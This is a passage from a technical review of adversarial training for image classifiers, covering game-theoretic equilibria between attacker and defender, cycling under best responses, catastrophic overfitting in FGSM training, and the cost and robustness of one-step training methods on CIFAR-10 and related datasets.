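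The measured benefit on images is small so far. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and tested them with versions of PGD adapted to mixtures, using 100 steps and five restarts. The mixtures were a little over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The theorem relates the performance of an optimal mixture to the best attack, but doesn't establish how much the mixture improves on one good classifier.

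### Limiting computation instead of distance

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues say in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) that they generalise Pal and Vidal's result to a broader class of attacks and defences, with a slightly different payoff. Their two players can choose any program, represented as a Boolean circuit, up to a size limit. There are finitely many such circuits, so a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees an equilibrium in randomised strategies.

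In this game, one player trains a classifier and hides a watermark in it. A watermark is a set of test inputs that look ordinary but on which anyone who merely copies the classifier will make many mistakes. The other player receives the classifier and the test inputs, and tries either to answer them correctly or to recognise that they are a test. Depending on the value of the game, Głuch and colleagues show that at least one of three things exists for every learnable task:

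- A watermark that a player with much less computing power cannot remove.
- A defence, meaning a classifier that either makes few errors on the inputs it receives or detects that they are not ordinary ones.
- A transferable attack, meaning inputs that no defender of comparable size can tell from ordinary data and that fool all such defenders.

The third possibility can occur, but the example of it relies on encryption. The attacker encrypts an input that lies close to the decision boundary, and the defender cannot tell it from any other encrypted input. For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power.

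The result is broader than Pal and Vidal's because it allows any efficient attack. But it uses no perturbation budget or gradient, and it lets the defender refuse to answer. The equilibrium strategies come from an existence theorem that doesn't describe them, so the result doesn't identify FGM as one of them.

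## What happens when attacker and defender keep answering each other?

An equilibrium can exist without the players ever reaching it. In matching pennies, two players who always respond to the opponent's last move repeat the same cycle of moves, although choosing at random would be stable. Adversarial training resembles this kind of play, since the defender repeatedly computes an attack on the current classifier and adjusts the classifier to withstand it.

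### Training against the current attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on each image and its FGSM version at the same time, with the objective:

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5 as a first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not tune it. The perturbation depends on θ, so they kept recomputing it against the current network as the parameters changed.

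On MNIST, a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error rate of 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used the larger network's error rate on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training it, because its error rate on ordinary ones had leveled off.

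The 17.9% measures resistance to FGSM only. Training against a one-step attack can also suddenly stop protecting against stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Eighty rounds on handwritten digits

In the 2014 method, the attack changes with every small update to the network. Hamm and Mehra instead finished training the network before each new attack. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, computed FGSM examples against it, and retrained it on an equal mixture of original and altered images. They then attacked the retrained network and retrained it again, continuing for 80 rounds.

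Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a step of 0.3 corresponds to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives error rates for that step size. The round-1 attack is FGSM computed on the undefended network, the round-2 attack is computed on the network after one retraining, and so on. The last column gives the error rate under FGSM computed on the network in that row.

| Network | No attack | Round-1 attack | Round-2 attack | Round-80 attack | Fresh FGSM |
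|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.6% | 98.3% | 56.6% | 8.7% | 98.3% |
| After 1 round | 1.0% | 1.5% | 89.2% | 8.0% | 89.2% |
| After 2 rounds | 1.0% | 84.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 76.4% |
| After 80 rounds | 0.7% | 35.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The first retraining almost eliminated errors on the round-1 attack but left the network vulnerable to a new one. The second retraining fixed that vulnerability but undid most of the gain from the first, raising the error rate on the round-1 attack back up to 84.1%.

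After 80 rounds, the network misclassified 4.3% of new FGSM examples but still misclassified 35.2% of the round-1 examples, which were computed on the original network. An attacker could therefore cause about eight times as many errors by reusing the round-1 examples, so FGSM was far from a best response to the final network.

Hamm and Mehra also trained a neural network to attack. It had three hidden layers of 300 units, took an image and its correct label, and produced an altered image within the same max-norm limit. Eighty rounds of FGSM had taught the 80th classifier to resist FGSM but gave it little protection against this network, which caused an error rate of 88.7% when trained against it.

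The CIFAR-10 experiment lasted 40 rounds. With a step of 0.05, fresh FGSM caused 53.3% errors after one round and 58.8% after 40, so the defender made no progress. With a step of 0.08, the FGSM error rate fell from 53.3% to 33.8%, but the error rate under the attack network rose from 67.8% to 79.7%.

### Why the weights keep changing sign

Poor attacks can make the attacker and defender go in circles, but Balcan and colleagues proved that this can also happen in a linear game where both players find exact best responses every time.

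In their game, input i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and the inputs are independent given the label. The defender chooses weights w to minimise the average hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The attacker perturbs the inputs by −yε · sign(w), which is a best response to any linear classifier. An input is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, meaning the attacker can shift its class means to or past zero.

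According to the theorem, a non-robust input with a positive weight in one round has a zero or negative weight in the next. The proof has two steps.

1. The attacker lowers this input by ε in the positive class and raises it by ε in the negative class. The average of y · xᵢ was μᵢ and is now μᵢ − ε, which is at most zero.
2. The defender cannot gain from a positive weight on such an input. Let R be the contribution of all the other inputs to the margin, so the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − R − wᵢyxᵢ). This is convex in yxᵢ, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. With the other inputs held fixed, the average loss is therefore at least max(0, 1 − R), the loss with wᵢ = 0. Setting wᵢ to zero does not raise the hinge loss and strictly lowers the penalty, so no positive weight can be a best response.

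The second step relies on independence, which keeps the average of yxᵢ the same whatever the other inputs are. Reversing the signs in the argument shows that a negative weight becomes zero or positive. If the weight is zero, the attacker does not change that input, and the defender may start using it again.

The earlier two-input example shows the cycle in numbers. The first input averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ε = 0.2, only the second is non-robust. Suppose the defender always chooses the most accurate linear classifier for the data as last attacked. (This replaces the hinge loss, but the signs behave the same way.)

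| Round | Weights | Accuracy on the data used to choose them | Accuracy after the attacker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| 1 | (1, −50) | 98.4% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | (1, 150) | above 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 3 | (1, −50) | 98.4% | below 0.1% |

The attacker's first reply moves the second input's average in the positive class from 0.1 to −0.1, so the defender reverses the sign of that input's weight. The attacker's next reply moves the average to 0.3, and the defender reverses the sign again. From round 1 on, the defender alternates forever between the same two classifiers, each nearly perfect against the attack it answers but nearly useless against the next one.

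A weight that must keep changing sign could still shrink towards zero, in which case the weights would converge. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one reliable input and many weak ones. The reliable input equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The others have positive averages below ε/2 and bounded variances. Let M be the Euclidean length of the list of weak averages, and let σ, at least 1, be an upper limit on every standard deviation. The weights never converge if:

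p < 1 − ½(σ/M + λ/(2M²)) − ½σ√(2/λ)

With 10,000 weak inputs that each average 0.1, M is 10. If λ = 20 and σ = 1, the condition holds for any p below about 0.74. In general, the condition requires many weak inputs and a heavy enough penalty on the weights.

Under this condition, the non-robust inputs keep at least a fixed share of the squared weight in every round. Their weights must reverse or vanish in the next round, so the weight vector changes by at least the length of its non-robust part. If the weights converged, these changes would shrink to zero, and so would the non-robust part and therefore the whole vector. But Balcan and colleagues also prove that the vector's length stays above a positive constant, so the weights cannot converge.

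### The equilibrium that the players miss

The same game always has an equilibrium. If the averages μᵢ are positive, the attacker in the proof moves each robust input by ε against the label, as the sign attack does, but each non-robust input by only μᵢ. The non-robust inputs then average zero in both classes.

By the argument above, the defender's best response puts zero weight on an input with zero averages. The attacker then can't affect the loss by changing that input, so moving it by μᵢ is as good as any other allowed move and is therefore a best response.

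Unlike the equilibrium attack, the sign attack on the equilibrium classifier leaves the non-robust inputs unchanged, because the classifier gives them zero weight and sign(0) = 0. This is also a best response to that classifier, but the attack and classifier aren't a stable pair if the non-robust inputs are worth using, since the defender would put weight back on them. In the two-input example, the equilibrium attack moves the second input by 0.1, like the optimal attack in the transfer game of Bose and colleagues.

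Balcan and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of their game has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust inputs. For any two equilibria, the classifier from one is also a best response to the attack from the other. The penalty on the weights makes the defender's best response to any attack unique, so the two classifiers must be identical.

Matching the averages is enough only because the defender is linear and the inputs are independent. Balcan and colleagues point out that an input can have the same average in both classes but distributions so different in shape that no allowed perturbation makes them similar. A nonlinear classifier could still use such an input.

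### Putting the attacker's reply into the loss

The defender can avoid the cycle by minimising the loss with the attacker's reply already substituted in, as shown earlier for the logistic loss. With the hinge loss and the penalty on the weights, the quantity to minimise is:

average of max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. The attack term changes with the weights the defender is choosing, whereas in alternating play the defender fits new weights to an attack on the old ones. A weight wᵢ on a non-robust input raises the margin by at most |wᵢ||μᵢ| on average, and the attack lowers it by ε|wᵢ|. The weight therefore never gives a net gain, and they prove that its optimal value is zero.

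They compared the two methods on synthetic data with one input that matched the label 70% of the time and 2,000 weak inputs with an average and standard deviation of 0.01. With ε = 0.02, the alternating method reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% robust accuracy, while the substituted loss gave 70% for both. The robust accuracies are exact because the classifier is linear. The alternating method's weights kept fluctuating, even though the settings don't satisfy the sufficient condition for non-convergence.

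A linear classifier for MNIST zeros and ones behaved similarly. With ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% with the substituted loss and 20% with the alternating method. With ε = 96/255, the figures were about 50% and 0%.

In the MNIST experiment, the defender took five gradient steps per round instead of computing an exact best response. Balcan and colleagues also varied the number of steps. With one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps the alternating method lost ten percentage points, and with three it lost almost twenty. They found this surprising, but a theorem from 1967 explains it.

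### When the defender can ignore the attacker's reaction

Let Φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an input can cause. To reduce Φ by gradient descent, the defender needs its gradient with respect to θ. This looks difficult because the best perturbation δ* itself changes with θ. Danskin's theorem states that, if δ* is the only maximiser and the loss is smooth enough in θ, the defender can treat δ* as a constant:

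gradient of Φ(θ) = gradient of J(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

A small change in θ may shift the best perturbation δ* slightly, but because δ* already maximizes the loss, that shift has almost no effect on the loss. The defender can therefore compute the best response, treat the altered image as an ordinary training example, and take a gradient step. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to justify adversarial training.

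In the linear game, the theorem implies that both training methods take the same first step in each round. When an example has a positive hinge loss and the perturbation is held fixed at −yε · sign(w), the gradient with respect to w is −yx + ε · sign(w). The substituted loss has the same gradient as long as no weight is zero. From the second step on, the alternating method uses a perturbation computed for the weights at the start of the round, which fits the current weights less well the further they move.

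Adversarial training of deep networks normally recomputes the attack at every update, so it is closer to the one-step version than to the full best responses in the cycling theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such training must cycle. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of exact best responses may fail in practice.

Danskin's theorem needs more care when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Ilyas and colleagues state a version for losses that are convex in the parameters, in which Φ has a set of generalised gradients consisting of the gradients at all the tied perturbations and every weighted average of them. Mądry and colleagues had concluded that the gradient at one maximiser gives a direction that lowers Φ. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre et al. (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in which a step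 based on one optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

When two perturbations tie for the highest loss, a gradient step against only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the defender has two parameters, a and b, and the perturbations give losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b, which tie at a = b = 0. The first loss has gradient (1, 2), so a step of size t against it leads to a = −t and b = −2t. The first loss falls by 5t, but the second rises by 3t, so the worst case gets worse however small t is. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses.

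Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such a combined direction. It approximates the steepest direction from a finite set of adversarial examples, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But Latorre et al. concede that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, and that current theory doesn't explain why.

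### What the sign function hides

Danskin's theorem also requires a true maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because PGD does not solve the attacker's problem exactly, though the training seems to work well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a perturbation far from optimal can give the defender a misleading gradient. The risk is greater with FGSM than with PGD.

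Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, because the function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. A defender who differentiates the FGSM objective therefore gets no information about how the attack will react to a change in the parameters. By Danskin's theorem, the defender doesn't need this information if FGSM is an exact best response. Otherwise, lacking it can lead the defender to change the parameters in the wrong direction.

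Suppose that moving an input by δ changes the loss by aδ − δ³, where a is a parameter the defender controls and ε = 1. For a small positive a, FGSM sets δ = 1, which changes the loss by a − 1. The slope with respect to a is 1, so the defender lowers a. But the attacker's best response is δ = −1, which changes the loss by 1 − a, so lowering a increases the worst-case loss. As soon as a drops below zero, FGSM switches to δ = −1, and the change in loss jumps from about −1 to about +1, which the defender could not have predicted from the gradient.

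Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks without this defect, such as adding a multiple of the gradient itself rather than of its sign. Training could then account for the attacker's reaction, but it improved the network much less. They suggested that these adversarial examples may have been too easy.

### A penalty on the gradient

Hamm and Mehra derived a correction from the version of the attack that omits the sign. The attacker adds ηg to the input, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and η is a small number. Changing θ affects the loss on the altered input directly, as in ordinary training, and also indirectly, because g and hence the perturbation depend on θ. To first order in η, the indirect effect equals the gradient of (η/2)‖g‖₂² with respect to θ, so the defender can include it by adding (η/2)‖g‖₂² to the training loss. This penalty discourages steep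 slopes that an attacker could exploit.

In their experiments, Hamm and Mehra added the penalty but generated the examples with FGSM. The sign step has no such second effect except where a sign flips, so the penalty is better understood as extra regularisation than as an exact correction. The table gives each MNIST classifier's highest error rate under the FGSM attacks they report. For the two lower rows, training alternated throughout between updating the attack and updating the classifier.

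| Defence | Step 0.1 | Step 0.2 | Step 0.3 | Step 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rounds of retraining | 11.7% | 13.1% | 35.2% | 68.8% |
| Alternating updates, no penalty | 4.4% | 15.7% | 13.0% | 35.5% |
| Alternating updates with penalty | 2.5% | 8.5% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped at three of the four step sizes. Updating the attack continually also worked better than full retraining at three of the four, as expected if out-of-date attacks are part of the problem. Neither method protected against the attack network, which caused a 100% error rate on the penalised classifier at a step size of 0.3.

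Training against the attack network instead didn't reliably protect classifiers from FGSM, so a defender can't count on training against one kind of attack to protect against another. On MNIST at the same step size, Hamm and Mehra's classifier had an error rate of 1.8% under the attack network and 11.6% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way had error rates of 73% to 78% under FGSM.

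### Moving only part of the way

The linear game cycles because the players jump all the way to their best responses. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, Farokhi (2019) finds an equilibrium by having the players move only a fraction of the way towards their best responses. This fraction shrinks like 1/k as the number of rounds k grows.

Farokhi's game resembles spam filtering. The attacker can alter only inputs from the positive class, by applying a linear transformation and adding Gaussian noise, and the average squared change must stay within a limit. The attacker tries to make the classifier miss these inputs, while the defender tries to catch them and still classify at least a set share of the negative inputs correctly. Both classes follow Gaussian distributions, so Farokhi can compute each player's best response by convex optimisation.

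He claims that the procedure converges to an equilibrium because the two payoffs always add to 1, and he cites a general theorem instead of giving a proof. The shrinking steps must matter as well as the constant sum, because full best responses cycle in the game that Balcan and colleagues study, which is also zero-sum.

In the two-input example, suppose the attacker plays the average of all its best responses so far, and the defender answers that average. The attacker's first, third and fourth best responses lower the second input in the positive class by 0.2, and its second raises it by 0.2. On average, these four responses lower the input by 0.1, the equilibrium move. Later averages move away from 0.1 and back by smaller and smaller amounts, and the defender's weight on the second input approaches zero.

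Farokhi tested the method on the medical records of 70,000 people. The attacker forges a record so that someone with heart disease passes a life-insurance check. Without an attack, the classifier missed 20.0% of people with heart disease. It missed 97.6% when the attacker responded to it, and the equilibrium classifier missed 63.0% under the equilibrium attack.

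## Why does training against the one-step attack sometimes collapse?

In the linear game, the defender's weights keep changing sign because the defender fits each new classifier to the previous attack. A deep network trained on FGSM examples can instead lose almost all its resistance to PGD within a few hundred updates, while still classifying FGSM examples correctly. The training loss measures performance only on FGSM's perturbations, so the defender can lower it without becoming robust, by making the loss so nonlinear in the input that FGSM is a poor response.

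### Hiding a peak from the attacker

Suppose the attack budget is ε = 1 and moving an input by δ changes its loss by cδ + 4hδ(1 − δ). Then c is the change in loss at the edge of the budget, δ = 1, and h is roughly the height of a bump halfway there. In all three cases below, the slope at the original input is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1.

| c | h | Change in loss under FGSM | Change under the best response |
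|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
| −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | 1.95 |

With h = 0, the loss is a straight line and FGSM is exact. Raising h to 2 leaves the training loss unchanged, because h has no effect at δ = 1, but an attacker who stops near δ = 0.5 does about twenty times as much damage. Training on FGSM examples therefore gives the defender no reason to keep h small. In the last row, the defender has also pushed c below zero, and FGSM makes the input easier to classify.

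The same kind of curvature made FGSM backfire in the earlier one-dimensional example, but here training creates it. No single parameter of a real network corresponds to h, so only experiments can show whether such bumps appear.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues saw an early sign of the problem in 2016, when some networks they had trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images. They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label, which a network can learn to use. With two classes and a linear score, the perturbation depends only on the label, so it fully identifies the label. Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing one-step training examples from another label, such as the one with the lowest predicted probability.

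The effect can be extreme. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FGSM on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images. The network correctly classified 36.5% of unaltered images and 80.8% of FGSM examples, but only 0.4% of images under AutoAttack.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues gave a broader explanation. The one-step training problem has a degenerate solution, in which the parameters weaken the attack instead of making the network robust. Researchers blame this effect, called gradient masking, for the gap between one-step and multi-step results on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network.

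To get past the distorted region around an image, Tramèr and colleagues take a random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is Gaussian noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y))

Together, the two steps move no coordinate by more than ε. As a defence, the paper also trains networks on examples computed from other, fixed networks. The defender cannot weaken those examples by changing its own parameters.

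### What the collapse looks like during training

When this failure is sudden, it is called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded it on CIFAR-10, using plain FGSM training with ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

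Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. These are the last checkpoint before the collapse and the first one after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Ordinary accuracy rises because, once the FGSM step no longer fools the network, the network is in effect training on unaltered images. Short PGD attacks can also miss the collapse. When Pan attacked with only three steps of 2/255, accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

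Images become vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be the ones the network had classified by a narrow margin. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a partly similar order.

Teymourian and colleagues found the hidden bump by attacking trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets other than the 8/255 used in training. The entries are accuracies.

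| Training and attack | ε = 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, FGSM attack | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| FGSM training, PGD attack | 0.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| PGD training, FGSM attack | 70.9% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| PGD training, PGD attack | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

The FGSM-trained network is far more accurate at 5/255 than at 3/255, so the full FGSM step is not a best response at 5/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to handle particular step lengths. The PGD-trained network, by contrast, loses accuracy steadily as the budget grows.

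Collapse also depends on the architecture and the data. A small vision transformer trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 had 25.4% accuracy under both FGSM and ten-step PGD. The same design trained on PathMNIST had 82.4% accuracy under FGSM but only 8.2% under PGD.

### Adding noise before the step

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter revived one-step training in 2020 with *Fast Is Better than Free*. Their attack starts from a uniformly random point in the box, takes one sign step and clips the result back to the box. Combined with other standard methods for speeding up training, it produced a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 in six minutes. They also identified catastrophic overfitting as the reason earlier attempts had failed.

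The toy loss shows how a random start can help. If the attack starts at a random point between −1 and 0, the slope there is positive and a step of 1 lands between 0 and 1, on the bump. This happens for half of all starting points, so the training loss now depends on h and the defender has a reason to reduce h.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, 2020) argues that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller, rather than through randomness itself. If the gradient kept the same signs throughout the box, a random start followed by a step of ε and clipping would change each pixel by 0.75ε on average, instead of ε. The loss has less room to curve over a shorter distance, but this also suggests that collapse will return when ε grows.

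Collapse can return even with random starts. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random starts and ε = 16/255. It collapsed in epoch 13 and finished with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under ten-step PGD.

Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which uses more noise and no clipping, in *Make Some Noise* (2022). It usually moves each pixel by a random amount between −2ε and 2ε and then takes a sign step of ε, so a training perturbation can be up to three times as large as the budget. Teymourian and colleagues measured 29.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. Zhao and colleagues had found that random starts with clipping failed at that budget.

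N-FGSM still needs the right settings for each dataset. On PathMNIST, its usual settings gave 18.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Halving the sign step raised this to 37.1%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

### Keeping the gradient aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, acts on the gradient instead of the attack. They add a penalty to the training loss:

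λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)))

Here η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way.

FGSM depends more on gradient alignment than on strict linearity. If every entry of the gradient kept its sign throughout the box, moving any coordinate in its FGSM direction would always raise the loss, so FGSM would be an exact best response no matter how much the slopes changed in size. A cosine close to 1 doesn't guarantee this, because small entries can change sign without affecting the cosine much, but those entries usually have little effect on the loss.

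Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and only a few filters, so the collapse doesn't require depth or a large number of parameters.

The penalty slows training because, to reduce it, the defender has to differentiate the input gradients again with respect to the parameters. In Pan and Yao (2026), *FastAT Benchmark*, which compares training methods under the same conditions, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 32 for N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign no longer saved time over PGD training, taking 10.0 hours compared with 7.9.

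### Three explanations of the cause

A distorted loss explains why PGD succeeds where FGSM fails, but not why the distortion appears so suddenly during training. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes a feedback loop that may explain this. For some training images, the loss falls after the attack step, as in the last row of the toy example. Training on these "abnormal adversarial examples" bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them can prevent the collapse.

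Abnormal examples seem to appear too late to be the first cause of the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues followed several indicators through one collapse. The alignment between gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. The number of abnormal examples rose only after that. Abnormal examples could still speed up a collapse that has already begun, and Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on them makes the distortion worse.

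Zhao and colleagues offer a second explanation, a modern version of label leaking based on backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen label whenever a hidden pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class and that the network develops a separate pathway for detecting it.

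To test the idea, they kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled it. With ε = 16/255 and random starts, this raised the final accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 34.0%. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs, while an ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not.

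Some of Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the trigger idea less well. The FGSM directions for different classes formed distinct groups in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. If the perturbations in a collapsed network carried a strong sign of the class, we would expect the groups to be distinct there. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more alike.

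Pan looks for the cause in the weights and tracks their moving average, to which the current weights contribute 0.05% at each update. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current one collapsed. The slow update explains part of this difference, since 95% of the average still comes from before the last 100 batches. The results over many epochs are more informative. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the current network collapsed, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never collapsed in the other seven.

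Pan then followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack along the way. On the lines that ended in a collapsed network, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the loss does very little to oppose this movement, so random fluctuations in training can carry the weights out of the robust region.

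The 7.5% change in training loss may be more significant than it looks. Pan uses label smoothing, which sets the training targets below full confidence, so even a perfect network has a loss of roughly 1.5, while uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change is therefore more than a tenth of the gap between these two losses. Pan also concedes that the assumption that the weights drift without a persistent direction fails for plain FGSM training, where these measurements were made. Something must be pushing the weights there, and feedback from abnormal examples is one candidate.

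The two accounts of the weights also seem to disagree about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues blame outlying weights, whereas Pan found the damage spread widely. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The findings are compatible if the outliers are scattered across many layers. The experiments also used different budgets and attacks for training.

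Noise, gradient alignment and a penalty on outlying weights all prevent the collapse in some settings, but each fits a different explanation, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right. The order of events is better evidence. Pan saw the training attack's direction diverge from PGD's over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and Teymourian and colleagues also saw gradients lose their alignment first. In both studies, FGSM was becoming a worse response before the network visibly lost its robustness.

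### Adjusting the step or the loss

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, tries to stop FGSM from stepping over the peak. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a trial step of length α along p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ before the trial step and p · g′ after it. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at a step length of:

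α* = α / (1 − p · g′ / ‖g‖₁)

For the earlier loss δ − 3δ², the slope is 1 at the start and 0.4 after a trial step of 0.1. The formula gives a step of 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6, which is the best response. If the slope doesn't fall, SORA uses its maximum step, 2ε.

Computing g′ takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs backpropagation on the altered image and only has to continue it to the input. But g′ is available only after that image has been attacked, so SORA applies a running estimate to the next batch, with a fixed number in place of α. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*. SORA nearly always used the maximum step on CIFAR-10, but adjusted the step throughout training on PathMNIST.

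You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change what the defender minimises. Let f be the network's scores for the original image, f′ its scores for the altered one, and q the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores at f. Then:

loss at f′ ≤ loss at f + q · (f′ − f) + ¼‖f′ − f‖₂²

The bound holds because the cross-entropy's curvature with respect to the scores never exceeds ½. The defender minimises the right-hand side.

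This weakens the incentive to make FGSM examples easy to classify. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a score of 1 and the other label 0, so the loss is 0.31. If the attack changes the scores to 2 and −1, the ordinary loss on the altered image falls to 0.05, but the bound falls only to 0.28. Widening the gap between the scores further would lower the ordinary loss but raise the bound.

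On CIFAR-10, the bound raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% and its training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. It also raised the accuracy of PGD training from 48.3% to 49.9%. It made almost no difference for two other one-step methods, and it lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5% with Wong's random starts. You and Lee suggest that these random-start examples are too poor, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places.

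### What one-step training now costs and achieves

Pan and Yao trained networks with more than twenty methods for 100 epochs each, using the same architecture on each dataset and no extra data. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, measured under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images, and LIET removes label information during training.

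| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

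Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. How far they surpass it depends on which PGD row one uses. The one-step methods all use averaged weights, so the last row is the fairer comparison. Against it, LIET is about half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and level on Tiny-ImageNet, at well under half the training time. (Pan is also a co-author of LIET.)

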